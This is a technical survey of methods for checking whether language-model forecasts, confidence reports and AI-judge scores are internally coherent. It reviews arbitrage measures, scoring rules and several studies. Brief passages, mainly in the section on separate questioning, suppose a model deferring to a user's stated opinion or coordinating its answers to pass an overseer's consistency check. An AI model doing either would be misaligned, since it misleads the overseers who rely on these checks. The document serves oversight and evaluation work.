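The two measures treat small probabilities differently. Under the logarithmic measure, a violation near the middle of the scale must be about 0.1 to reach the 0.01 threshold, while near the bottom, answers of 0.04 for A and 0.01 for B are enough. With a capped stake, the profit from that pair is only 0.015, compared with 0.05 for a violation of 0.1 anywhere on the scale. An overseer asking about rare disasters will probably prefer the logarithmic version, because the difference between a 1% and a 4% chance of an explosion matters a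 great deal.

Both measures also detect faults that pairwise comparisons miss. For example, the model that gave 0.9 to each of the three receptors separately and 0.5 to all three together put every entailing pair in the right order. But a bettor who buys a quarter of a unit of A, the claim about all three, and sells a quarter of a unit of each of the other claims is sure to gain at least 0.05.

### What coherence guarantees about accuracy

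A related theorem supports coherence without relying on bets. It concerns proper scoring rules, which penalize inaccurate forecasts in a way that rewards honesty. Under a squared-error penalty such as the Brier score, someone who believes a claim has a 0.6 probability expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 0.6 and 0.2425 for saying 0.65. If the penalty were the absolute difference, saying 0.65 would cut the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47, so that rule rewards exaggeration and is not proper.

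*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proved that, under any continuous proper scoring rule, for every incoherent forecast there is a coherent one with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. No forecast has a lower penalty than a coherent one in every outcome. The receptor answers incur a total squared-error penalty of 0.52 if the compound blocks all three receptors or none, and 0.72 if it blocks one or two. Answering 0.5 to both questions incurs a penalty of 0.50 in every case.

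The guarantee applies only to the total error, so an individual forecast can get worse. In the election example from Yuan and colleagues, averaging the forecasts of 0.40 and 0.50 changes both to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, this makes the first forecast less accurate but reduces the sum of the squared errors from 0.040 to 0.025.

The theorem also compares an incoherent forecast only with its own repaired version, so it doesn't imply that a coherent forecaster scores better than an incoherent one. If the compound is inert, a coherent model that gave A 0.90 and B 0.95 has a penalty of 1.71, more than three times that of the incoherent receptor answers. Experiments are needed to find out whether coherent models tend to be more accurate.

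### Ten rules compared with the Brier score

Paleka and colleagues collected questions whose answers became known after the models' training data ended. They took 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and had language models write another 1,000 based on news articles. Because news articles report what happened, the answer to questions based on them is usually yes, so the researchers also had GPT-4o swap in other countries or companies. For example, it changed a question about a software upgrade at Tesla to one about Ford.

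GPT-4o then built related questions from these. When a rule needed two unrelated starting questions, it also rated how sensible the combination was, to avoid questions such as SpaceX's value given Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Another call checked the logic, and for entailment it had to reject any pair whose inference needed an extra assumption. For example, "At least half the world's population will live in Asia by 2050" does not entail "Asia will have at least 3 billion residents", because the world's population could shrink. But the prompt also listed as valid the step from "a computer can receive emails" to "a computer is connected to the internet", which fails for a computer on a closed office network. That example might lead the checker to accept some pairs that aren't entailments.

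The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and o1-mini. They ran some both with and without written reasoning, for a total of 15 forecasters, and each forecaster answered every question separately. Each rule had 500 sets of questions, but the researchers used only 50 for o1-preview because it was expensive. They excluded any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for answering 0.5 to every question.

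The table shows the correlation between arbitrage profit on each rule and Brier score across forecasters. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The last column gives the share of sets on which o1-mini exceeded the 0.01 threshold.

| Rule | Requirement | Correlation, site questions | Correlation, news questions | o1-mini failures (site / news) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
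| Entailment | p(X) ≤ p(Y) if X entails Y | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27% / 18% |
| Negation | p(X) + p(not X) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58% / 52% |
| Paraphrase | p(X) = p(Y) if they mean the same | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56% / 53% |
| And | p(X and Y) is at most the smaller of p(X) and p(Y), and at least p(X) + p(Y) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24% / 23% |
| Or | p(X or Y) is at least the larger of p(X) and p(Y), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48% / 48% |
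| And–or | p(X) + p(Y) = p(X or Y) + p(X and Y) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65% / 57% |
| But | p(X or Y) = p(X) + p(Y and not X) | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60% / 63% |
| Conditional | p(X) × p(Y given X) = p(X and Y) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41% / 66% |
| Double conditional | the same with three claims | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30% / 54% |
| Expected evidence | p(X) is the average of p(X given Y) and p(X given not Y), weighted by the chance of each | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47% / 45% |
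| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

The entailment rule was among the easiest to satisfy, and it correlated only moderately with accuracy. Part of that correlation must come from better models being better at everything. Paleka and colleagues compared the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general exam for language models, and got correlations of 0.55 on the site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. Both were slightly higher than the correlations for the entailment rule, although the exam has nothing to do with forecasting. All these correlations are based on at most 14 forecasters, the number left after the researchers dropped the weakest. With 14 forecasters, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, and several of the forecasters were the same model with a different prompt.

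The conditional rules did much better. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything satisfies seven of the ten rules, including entailment. That forecaster breaks the "but" rule, which would need 0.5 + 0.5 to equal 0.5, and the two conditional rules, which would need 0.5 × 0.5 to equal 0.5. These three rules also tracked accuracy best on the news questions, perhaps because uninformative answers fail them. Uninformative answers can pass the entailment rule because it only requires one probability to be no higher than the other.

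Even a high correlation wouldn't show that making a model more consistent makes it more accurate. When the researchers used the bettor's corrected prices to repair forecasts, the forecasts did not reliably improve.

Paleka and colleagues also wrote questions about events up to 2028, before anyone could check the answers. On these questions, GPT-4o failed 7% of the entailment pairs and 66% of the conditional sets when it wrote out its reasoning.

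### Fourteen questions about tomorrow's return

Andrews and Sarkar avoided doubtful entailments by choosing events whose relations follow from arithmetic. They gave a model a stock's daily returns for the past 60 trading days, in units of their standard deviation, and asked about the next day's return. Boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 divide the possible returns into four ranges. Excluding the impossible and certain events, these ranges combine to form 14 events, such as "below −1", "below 0" and "not between 0 and 1". The model answered each question in a separate session, to four decimal places. The sample had 100 stock-days from August to December 2025.

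If one of the 14 events entails another, as "below −1" entails "below 0", its probability cannot be higher than the other's. If an event divides into parts that do not overlap, the probabilities of the parts must add up to the probability of the whole. In one set of answers, the probability of a return between −1 and 0 was 0.4000, between 0 and 1 was 0.3833, and between −1 and 1 was 0.8167. The whole range is more probable than either part, as entailment requires, but the parts add up to only 0.7833. A bettor who buys a third of a unit on each part and sells a third of a unit on the whole at these prices gains 0.011 units whatever the return.

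Across 15 models, the average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. So for Mistral Small, the nearest coherent forecast typically differed from at least one answer by about 20 percentage points. Answering 0.5 to all 14 questions would pass every entailment check but score 0.25. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005 of GPT-OSS-120B's profit.

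The Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. Still, the two rankings nearly matched, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some models may have seen the actual returns in training, which could affect their accuracy but doesn't invalidate the coherence measure.

The correlation is probably higher for stock prices than it would be for other subjects. Past returns are of little use in predicting whether a stock will rise tomorrow, so one model can't have much useful information that another lacks. A forecaster who read every answer off a standard bell curve would expect a Brier score of about 0.205 if the curve were right, which is in the middle of the models' range. When all the models have about the same information, much of the difference in accuracy can come from incoherence itself, because answers that don't fit together add avoidable error to the score. In pharmacology or politics,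 the models' information differs far more, so coherence would explain less of the difference in accuracy.

When GPT-OSS-120B was asked about two stocks, adding joint events such as "A falls below −1 and B rises above 1" raised the profit by 0.0024 over the separate questions alone. Some increase is expected, because adding claims can never reduce the profit. The researchers therefore also compared sets of eight events each. In the linked sets, the probabilities of four joint events had to add up to the probability of one single-stock event. In the other sets, the joint events were spread out so that no such sum was complete. The linked sets gave a profit about 0.001 higher for two stocks, and about 0.002 higher in a similar test with two days. This shows that the model broke the extra equation, but it doesn't show that the model reasons worse about linked events, because the same errors can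 be present in the spread-out sets with no equation to reveal them.

Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. The researchers added one of seven short notes from the person asking, and most of them made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent, including "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way". Incoherence rose most, by up to about tenfold, when the person expressed optimism or admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%".

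One likely explanation is that the note pulls every answer towards the same number. Suppose the model would have given 0.2 to "below −1" and 0.8 to its opposite, and the gut feeling moves each answer halfway to 0.7. The answers become 0.45 and 0.75, which add up to 1.2. A monotonicity check would miss this, because moving two numbers the same fraction of the way towards a third never changes their order. For example, an answer of 0.5 for "below 0" would move to 0.6, which is still above the 0.45 for "below −1". An overseer who wants to know whether a model is deferring to the user's opinion should therefore ask about both a claim and its opposite.

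Useful information didn't always help either. GPT-OSS-120B became more coherent when told how often past returns had fallen in each range, but much less coherent when told to count them itself and start from the proportions, perhaps because it counted differently in different sessions. A news headline about the company also raised the profit considerably. Randomness explains little of this incoherence, since 95% of the model's answers to the standard questions were identical across five repetitions, and averaging the five improved coherence only slightly.

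### Wrong answers that agree with each other

Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain of one particular outcome is perfectly coherent, however implausible that outcome is. For example, a forecaster who is always sure that tomorrow's return will be above 1 assigns probability 1 to the seven events that include that range and 0 to the other seven. A single distribution produces all these answers, so the arbitrage profit is zero. On most days the return falls in another range, and then 8 of the 14 answers are completely wrong, which gives a Brier score of 0.57. Even if the forecaster were right on 16% of days, as a bell curve would suggest, its score would average about 0.48, more than twice that of the least accurate of the 15 models.

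No real model in the experiment behaved like that, which is why coherence and accuracy could correlate so closely. Developers had trained these models to be broadly informative. Coherence would be a poor guide to the accuracy of a model that had become overconfident in a consistent way.

Measuring how much error consistent answers can hide requires questions with known correct probabilities. Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, wrote 1,000 puzzles that contain all the information needed to calculate these probabilities. In one, a population has four groups of 67, 85, 9 and 79 objects, and a sensor gives the observed reading with probability 1/2, 9/10, 1 and 1/2 for objects in the respective groups. Multiplying each group's size by its probability gives weights of 33.5, 76.5, 9 and 39.5, so the probability that an object with this reading came from one of the first two groups is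 110/158.5, or 0.694. Jev, an online service that returns probabilities for decisions, gave 0.84 when asked this as a yes-or-no question and 0.97 when asked to choose between two options.

If p and p′ are two answers to the same question and q is the correct probability, then

$$\frac{|p-q| + |p'-q|}{2} = \frac{|p-p'|}{2} + \text{distance from } q \text{ to the interval between } p \text{ and } p'$$

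The left side is the average error. An overseer can calculate the first term on the right without knowing q. The last term is error that both answers share, and comparing them won't reveal it. In the example, the average error is 0.211, of which 0.065 comes from disagreement and 0.146 is shared, because both answers are too high by at least that much.

Chen and Li tested four systems, and the share of average error due to disagreement ranged from 11% for Kev, a small open-weight decision model, to 52% for Jev. Kev's two answers differed by only 0.06 on average, compared with 0.19 for Jev, but Kev's average error was higher, at 0.29 compared with 0.19. An overseer who had only asked the same question in two ways would therefore have preferred the wrong system. Kev was much less consistent than Jev on other rules. Its probabilities for a claim and the claim's opposite missed their required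 sum of 1 by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.09 for Jev. The identity holds for any model, but the percentages may not carry over to leading models or open-ended questions, because the test used artificial puzzles and three of the four systems were small models from one family.

An overseer usually has one model and wants to know which of its answers to trust. A correlation across models can't be used to identify them. Chen and Li tried keeping only the half of the puzzles on which a system's two answers were closest and acting on their average. This reduced losses for two of the four systems compared with keeping a random half, but it beat keeping the answers in which the system was most confident for only one system. When the penalty for declining to answer was a tenth of the penalty for a mistake, all these policies did worse than declining every question. Before relying on agreement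 to pick out good answers, an overseer should test whether it works for the model in use, using questions with known answers.

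## Confidence reports, with related questions asked apart or together

When a model answers a factual question, an overseer can also ask how likely the answer is to be right. Matta and colleagues applied the monotonicity constraint to these confidence reports. If getting one question right requires getting an easier one right, the model should be at least as confident on the easier one. They found frequent violations with one way of measuring confidence and few with another, but the low figure is weak evidence about the model.

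### A hard question with an easier one inside it

The questions came from MuSiQue, a collection of questions that take several steps, or hops, to answer. For example, "What is the capital of the country where Marie Curie was born?" has two hops: "In which country was Marie Curie born?" and, with the first answer filled in, "What is the capital of Poland?" The second hop leaves less to get wrong than the full question. For 1,500 questions, Matta and colleagues compared a model's confidence on the full question with its confidence on the second hop, and counted a violation when it was higher on the full question.

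They measured confidence in three ways:

- They asked the model, after it had answered, for the probability that its answer was correct.
- They showed the model the question and its answer, asked "True or False?", and compared the probabilities it gave to those two words as its next word.
- They asked the question 16 times, had a model sort the answers by meaning, and took the share of samples that agreed. They left out refusals and answers that ran out of space.

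Each question's score was the highest confidence in any of its 16 sampled answers. The main model was Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a small open-weight reasoning model. Its confidence, measured by agreement among samples, violated the constraint on 31.0% of questions. Where the confidence readings clustered near certainty, the rate was only 4.9%.

For five other models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the rates ranged from 14% to 40%. The published standard errors imply that these rates come from very few questions, such as 2 violations in 14 questions for the lowest rate and 14 in 35 for the highest. These samples are too small to rank the models.

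### Why near-certainty passes the check

A model that reports 1.0 for both questions satisfies the constraint, because equal numbers are allowed. A violation can occur only if confidence on the easier question is below 1.0. Taking the highest of 16 samples makes a value below 1.0 less likely. If each sample independently has a 20% chance of stating 1.0, about 97% of questions will have at least one 1.0 among their 16 samples.

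Researchers call this bunching saturation. Matta and colleagues showed that the model was wrong too often for saturation to be harmless. On another set of short factual questions, they added up the model's confidence in all the different answers it gave to each question. Only one answer can be right, so the total should be 1. With stated confidence, the total differed from 1 by 5.06 on average, which is like being certain of six incompatible answers. With the True-or-False reading, it differed by 4.13.

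Stated confidence also barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher stated confidence about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When answers were ranked by agreement among samples instead, the right one ranked higher 83% of the time.

Saturated confidence reports can also pass a check that catches other uninformative answers. Confidence on the full question should equal confidence on the first hop multiplied by confidence on the second, given the first. Answering 1.0 to everything satisfies this rule because 1 × 1 = 1, although answering 0.5 to everything violates it. Stated confidence missed the required product by only 0.06 on average, compared with 0.26 for agreement among samples.

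*Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports the same bunching in a model's ratings of its confidence in a partly finished solution. On a scale from 0 to 99, the model usually chose 98 or 99. When the choices were phrases, it usually chose one of the top two, "Highly likely" or "Almost certain".

An overseer should therefore look at the spread of the readings before counting violations, and report the rate among pairs where a violation was possible. If the reading for the easier question was at the maximum in 90% of pairs, an overall rate of 4.9% would mean that about half of the remaining pairs broke the constraint.

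### Whether the easier question really follows

Matta and colleagues say that the entailment holds by construction. It does hold between two claims. For example, "Marie Curie was born in Poland, and the capital of Poland is Warsaw" entails "the capital of Poland is Warsaw". But they measured confidence in whichever answer the model favoured, which may not come from the correct chain.

Suppose a model mistakenly believes, with 0.95 confidence, that Curie was born in France. It is certain that the capital of France is Paris and 0.9 confident that the capital of Poland is Warsaw. It will answer the full question with "Paris" at 0.95 and the second hop with "Warsaw" at 0.9. The test records a violation, but the model's confidence is coherent because a single probability distribution can produce both numbers.

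A small model answering obscure questions will sometimes be confidently wrong in this way, and the paper doesn't report how many of the violations have this cause. Counting only questions whose full version the model got right would remove many of these violations. Asking the model for the probabilities of the two claims themselves would be better still, because one claim strictly entails the other.

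The paper's appendix instead describes the *first* hop as the easier question. That entailment isn't strict either. A model can split its confidence between Poland and France as Curie's birthplace and still be certain that she was born in Europe, so it can rightly be more confident about the continent than about the country.

Chance also produces violations. Suppose a model's most common answer has a 90% chance of appearing in each sample, for both the full question and the easier one. With 16 samples of each, the count will be higher for the full question in about 38% of pairs. If every such excess counts as a violation, a model with no real difference in confidence could have a higher violation rate than the paper reports. Matta and colleagues report that many of the drops in confidence were substantial, so chance can't explain all the violations. They also argue that using more samples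 exposed inconsistency instead of reducing it, but they showed this for paraphrased questions, not for the entailment pairs.

For these reasons, the 31% shouldn't be read as the share of questions on which the model's beliefs are incoherent.

### Belief or measurement

Even if the entailment is strict and the samples are plentiful, a violation may come from how the model's beliefs were measured rather than from the beliefs themselves. As Matta and colleagues acknowledge, agreement among samples measures belief only if a model that is 70% sure of an answer gives that answer 70% of the time. A weather forecaster who is 70% sure of rain, by contrast, says yes every time someone asks whether it will rain.

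Forecasting results suggest that models can be like the weather forecaster. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of getting probabilities from five models on 100 prediction-market events. Asking for a probability directly gave Brier scores from 0.165 to 0.196. Asking for a yes or no ten times and using the share of yeses gave worse scores for every model, from 0.231 to 0.267. Agreement among samples was therefore the worse measure of confidence on these forecasts, although it was the better one on Matta and colleagues' factual questions. An overseer can't assume that a measure that works for one kind of question will work for another.

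Sampling can also create a violation out of probabilities that were in the right order. Matta and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, a setting that makes a model favour its likelier words. For a one-word answer, this amounts to squaring each answer's probability and rescaling so that they sum to 1. Suppose these are the model's probabilities before that step:

| Question | Favoured answer | Other answers | Favoured answer at temperature 0.5 |
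|---|---|---|---|
| Full question | 0.50 | ten at 0.05 each | 0.91 |
| Easier question | 0.60 | one at 0.40 | 0.69 |

The original numbers satisfy the constraint, but the sampled ones violate it by 0.22. Squaring nearly eliminates ten weak alternatives but leaves a single strong one with substantial weight. Taking more samples would not correct this, because it would only estimate the same distorted numbers more precisely.

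Matta and colleagues propose a way to tell incoherent beliefs from a faulty reading. If a reading stays the same when a question is reworded, they treat it as faithful and attribute any remaining violations to the model's beliefs. Agreement among samples fails that test, since rewording changed it by 0.16 on average. By their own criterion, the 31% can't be attributed to the model's beliefs, although they call these violations "model-level failures". Stated confidence changed by only 0.025, but mostly because it stayed near 1. Even a reading that passes the test could be unfaithful, because temperature can distort the readings for two wordings of a question in exactly the same way.

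Another approach is to read confidence from a model's internal activity with probes, small classifiers trained for that purpose. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models, using statements about city locations, medical indications and word definitions. The resulting probabilities were relatively close to coherent. The method didn't guarantee this, because the researchers estimated the probabilities of single statements separately from those of combinations. This gives some reason to think models are more coherent internally than their answers suggest. But the paper used different questions from Matta and colleagues, so its results don't show how much of the 31% comes from measurement.

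The choice of reading matters in longer conversations too. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) gave models clues one at a time and checked whether confidence rose as the clues accumulated. Agreement among samples often rose only weakly. With Qwen2.5 models, stated confidence sometimes rose the most steadily of all the readings, despite being poorly calibrated, meaning that it didn't match how often the answers were right. (Logic doesn't require confidence to rise here, since a surprising clue can be a good reason to become less sure.)

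### The same forecasts in separate chats and in one

All of these comparisons put related questions to the model separately. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested how much this separation matters. They took questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, and wrote related versions of them. They asked each set of questions twice, once with a new chat for every question and once in a single chat where the model could see its earlier answers.

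They tested the negation, paraphrase and monotonicity rules on ten scenarios each. Each monotonicity scenario was a set of six questions with rising thresholds, such as whether Russia would control at least 70%, 75%, 80%, 85%, 90% or 95% of Donbass at the end of October 2026. A set failed if any higher threshold got a larger probability than a lower one.

In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave "at least 70%" a probability of 0.60 and "at least 75%" a probability of 0.80. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.70 and 0.80. Qwen2.5-32B, an older model, gave Nvidia's share price a 0.30 chance of closing below $140 at some point in 2026 and a 0.60 chance of closing below $130. Someone could guarantee a profit by betting against any of these pairs. For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half of the scenarios allowed this.

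When related questions were asked in a single chat, failures fell sharply for all three models. Gemini failed in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma in one. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but don't keep the same set of beliefs from one conversation to the next.

The fall is too large to be chance, but the individual rates are very uncertain. With ten scenarios, five failures are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 81%, and the gap between Gemini's three failures and Gemma's one could easily be chance. The researchers also asked each question only once per setting, with some randomness in the answers, and counted any deviation as a failure, however small. A ladder of six has 15 pairs that can be out of order, so a model whose answers vary by a few points will often fail when the thresholds are close together.

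Some of the paired questions for the paraphrase rule differ slightly in meaning. In one pair, the first question asks whether federal courts will "block" restrictions on postal ballots, and the second asks whether they will "strike down" the restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Qwen gave blocking 0.70 and striking down 0.60, which is a reasonable order but counted as a failure. Gemini gave 0.30 and 0.35, which is still a mistake if striking a rule down is one way of blocking it. The ladders are a cleaner test because only a number changes from one question to the next.

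Andrews and Sarkar found a similar effect when they asked GPT-OSS-120B their 14 questions about a stock's next return. Showing the model all 14 events in one request removed most of the incoherence, and disputed wording can't explain the difference in this case.

### Nested markets with the prices on show

Yang and colleagues reported greater consistency among models. Their benchmark, Prophet Arena, uses events from the prediction market Kalshi, some of which have nested outcomes, such as bitcoin finishing the year above $200,000 or above $220,000. They scored each model by the share of neighbouring outcomes in the right order. Across 21 models and settings, scores ranged from 0.901 for Grok-3-Mini to 0.999 for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Filbry and colleagues also tested, scored 0.995.

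The two studies count failures differently. In Filbry and colleagues' test, a six-step ladder fails if there is a slip in any of its five neighbouring pairs. If slips were independent, about 41% of these ladders would fail at a score of 0.901, and about 2.5% at a score of 0.995. The counting method therefore explains a good deal of the difference between the studies' results for the weakest models in Prophet Arena, but very little of it for Gemini.

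The bigger difference is that the models in Prophet Arena received the whole list of outcomes and returned all the probabilities in one answer, so they could compare the numbers as they wrote them. They also saw recent news and current market prices. Those prices are usually in the right order because traders can profit when they aren't. A model that copied them, or moved them all slightly in the same direction, would score well without working out which outcome entails which. The high scores, which Yang and colleagues treat as a sign of mature logical reasoning, show that models rarely write a list of forecasts that is visibly out of order. Avoiding that error is much easier than giving consistent answers in separate conversations.

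### What separate questioning catches

Yuan and colleagues call incoherence "the rule rather than the exception" for language-model forecasters, because users ask about each event independently and nothing makes the answers consistent. Whether this is a fault in the model is debatable. Matta and colleagues say it is, since a person who is asked about rain in one conversation and about rain and cold in another is still bound by the rules of probability. But a person normally carries the same beliefs into both conversations, whereas two conversations with a model may be more like conversations with two different people. If two equally well-trained doctors see the same patient and one gives A a probability of 0.5 while the other gives B 0.3, they disagree, but neither has to be incoherent.

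*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) develops a similar idea by treating a model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability. Suppose half of all conversations bring out a view that gives A 0.5 and B 0.6, and the other half a view that gives A 0.2 and B 0.3. Each view obeys the constraint, but an overseer who asks about A in one conversation and B in another will sometimes get 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. These answers violate the constraint by 0.2, even though the model may have answered honestly both times.

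An overseer can test this explanation. If conversations bring out views at random, averaging the answers over many conversations should remove the violations, because an average of coherent forecasts is always coherent. In the example, the averages are 0.35 for A and 0.45 for B. But Andrews and Sarkar found that averaging did little to remove violations in GPT-OSS-120B. The model's answers seem to have reflected a different view for each question, and its answer to a given question changed little when the question was repeated. Showing the questions together can fix this kind of violation, while repeating them separately can't.

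Asking the questions together has its own weakness, because the first answer can anchor the later ones. If a model gives 0.60 for "at least 70% of Donbass" and can see that answer, it only has to give 0.60 or less for "at least 75%" to be consistent. If the overseer had started with the higher threshold, the model might have given 0.80 for it and then a higher number for the lower threshold. Both conversations would pass the check, despite very different forecasts. An overseer can test for this by asking the same questions in the opposite order in a new conversation and comparing the numbers.

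It makes sense to ask related questions together when the overseer needs a set of probabilities for a decision, since contradictory numbers are hard to act on. To find out whether the model has a stable view, the overseer should first ask each question separately, before the model has seen the others. This also makes it harder for the model to coordinate its answers deliberately. If the answers conflict, the overseer can then show the model both questions and both answers, and ask which number should change and why. A reason the overseer can check is more useful than agreement alone, because the model could produce agreement just by changing a number.

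Filbry and colleagues suggest giving AI systems that do science an explicit record of their beliefs that persists between conversations and that people can inspect. A model with such a record should do better when related questions are asked in separate chats. But a new chat is not a separate test if the model can look up its earlier answers, so an overseer who wants a separate test has to turn off the record or ask before the model has written anything relevant in it.

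## AI judges that score text

Developers often use one model to grade another's work because people can't read all of it. These AI judges rank models on benchmarks, filter training data and supply the rewards that models learn from. An overseer usually can't check each score, because that would mean grading the text themselves, which is the work the judge was supposed to save.

An overseer may know which way a score should move when the text changes. A directional test checks that the score doesn't move the other way. If a judge rates toxicity and someone adds an insult to a polite paragraph, the score should not fall. If a judge rates how well some evidence supports a claim, and someone changes "the method improves forecasts in this river basin" to "the method improves forecasts in every river basin", the judge should not rate the new claim as better supported.

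The river basin rule follows from logic if "supported" means "probable given the evidence". The claim about every basin entails the claim about this one, so the broader claim can't be more probable on the same evidence. The toxicity rule depends on how the judge's instructions define toxicity. If they define it as the average tone of a text, adding a mildly rude sentence to a vicious one could rightly lower the score. Starting from polite text avoids that problem.

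### Writing tests to fit the judge

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a fixed library of tests for AI judges. Most tests make a change that shouldn't matter, such as altering the spacing or paraphrasing the text, and check that the score stays the same. A few make a change that should alter the score. In one, the researchers edited 16 transcripts of AI agents handling harmful requests so that each transcript broke the judge's criteria. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14 of them, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. When the edits made transcripts meet the criteria instead, Opus got 15 of 16 right, so its mistakes were mostly too lenient. Sixteen transcripts are too few to rank the judges.

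A fixed library of changes works only if each change means the same thing for every judge. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) argue in *SANE* that it often doesn't, so they have an AI agent write new tests for each judge. The agent starts from six behavioural requirements: monotonicity, subadditivity, repeatability, robustness, dynamic range and calibration. (Subadditivity usually means that a whole scores no more than the sum of its parts.) The agent reads the judge's instructions, its code and some typical texts, and lists the abilities the judge needs. It then applies the requirements to each ability to produce recipes, each of which specifies a change and its expected effect on the score. Finally, it writes texts that follow the recipes.

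For a toxicity judge, one such ability was recognising toxic language without swear words. The agent took a neutral summary of a neighbourhood energy programme and added a sentence saying that the local association functioned at about the level of a daycare room and needed large print and pictures. The expected relation was

$$s_{\text{new}} \geq s_{\text{old}} - \varepsilon$$

where the two values of s are the toxicity scores and ε allows for random variation. The allowance prevents false alarms but can hide a steady decline. If ε is 0.05 and an overseer makes a text more toxic in ten steps, the score could fall by 0.5 without any step failing, so the overseer should also compare the first version with the last.

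Tests that a model writes can themselves be wrong. Ludwick and Hsiao count a test case only if it meets three conditions:

- The recipe fits what the judge is supposed to measure.
- The new text really makes the change that the recipe describes.
- The expected relation holds for this particular pair of texts.

GPT-5.2 voted three times on each condition, and the majority decided. The share of valid cases is the product of the three pass rates, each calculated among the cases that met the earlier conditions:

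$$0.812 \times 0.708 \times 0.987 \approx 0.57$$

The most common fault was therefore a text that didn't make the intended change.

Ludwick and Hsiao compared their method with the fixed library on judges of faithfulness (whether a summary sticks to its source), fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Claude Opus 5 wrote the texts for both. They sampled ten cases for each suitable recipe and kept the recipe if at least six were valid.

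| | SANE | Fixed library |
|---|---|---|
| Pairings of a recipe with a judge | 133 | 35 |
| Recipe suited the judge | 108 | 25 |
| At least six of ten cases valid | 77 | 21 |
| Found at least one fault | 31 | 10 |

SANE found faults in all five judges, while the fixed library found none in the professionalism and toxicity judges. But individual SANE recipes that passed validation were no more likely to find a fault: about 40% did, compared with 48% of the fixed library's. SANE's lead also shrank when the researchers kept only recipes with ten valid cases out of ten. That left SANE with 22 recipes, 8 of which found a fault, and the fixed library with 14, 7 of which did. Some of the faults may be due to chance, because a single failed case counted as a fault and each judge scored each text only once.

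The researchers also checked whether the tests could be used to identify the better judges. They ranked 11 models by pass rate on the faithfulness tests, and again by how well the models' scores separated faithful from unfaithful summaries in FaithBench, a benchmark labelled by people. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.85 when the tests came from SANE and 0.10 when they came from the fixed library, where good and bad judges had similarly high pass rates. With only 11 models, the SANE result is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.5 to 0.96. The comparison was also uneven, because SANE had 165 test cases and the library had 55. Even so, SANE's pass rates, which required no human labels, put the models in an order close to the one based on 777 labelled examples. The researchers compared rankings only for faithfulness, so it is unknown whether this would work for toxicity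 or fluency.

Some evidence suggests that directional tests are more informative than tests of stability. *Certifying the Judge* examined eight ways of scoring theorems and specifications written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A score should not rise when someone deletes part of a specification or inserts a bug. Obeying the rule about deletions was the best single predictor of whether a judge agreed with people, followed by obeying the rule about bugs. Stability across repeated runs and prompts was a weaker predictor. One of the eight was a random scorer, which made the test less demanding because a random scorer is easy to tell from a real judge.

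### One edit, two directions

Adding a relevant detail to a summary should lower its score for concision. If the detail supplies something important that the summary had left out, it should also raise the score for coverage. Ludwick and Hsiao use this example to show why a general test for wordiness can't have one expected result for all criteria. Similarly, a change in layout should not affect a score for faithfulness but may affect one for professionalism.

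An overseer therefore has to decide which way each edit should move the score on each criterion. This also allows a stronger test, in which the judge scores the same two summaries once for concision and once for coverage. A judge that simply gives longer texts higher scores will pass on coverage but fail on concision.

Many judges might fail these checks because they respond weakly when the criterion changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 conversations about health, kept the answers fixed and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, although the researchers looked them over.

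### Stretching a claim's scope or strength

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. They stretched claims in two ways. Scope edits make a claim cover more cases, for example by changing "some" to "all". Strength edits make the claim firmer without changing which cases it covers, for example by deleting "may" or adding "substantially".

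Either kind of edit usually produces a claim that entails the original. "The method reduces noise" entails "the method may reduce noise", and a claim about every basin entails a claim about one. The monotonicity constraint therefore applies to both kinds in the same way. Earlier researchers deliberately combined them, according to Chen and colleagues, who wanted to know whether judges respond to both equally.

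One language model wrote the edits, a model from a different family checked them, and three human annotators decided which edits made a claim go too far. The annotators read all 478 pairs of sentences along with the evidence. Without knowing which sentence was the original, they said which one, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported. On average, two annotators gave the same answer for 85% of pairs. The majority confirmed 246 of the 288 edits meant to stretch a claim. The other 190 edits were controls meant to leave the claim unchanged, for example by changing the formatting or making the style more formal. The researchers kept 96 of those.

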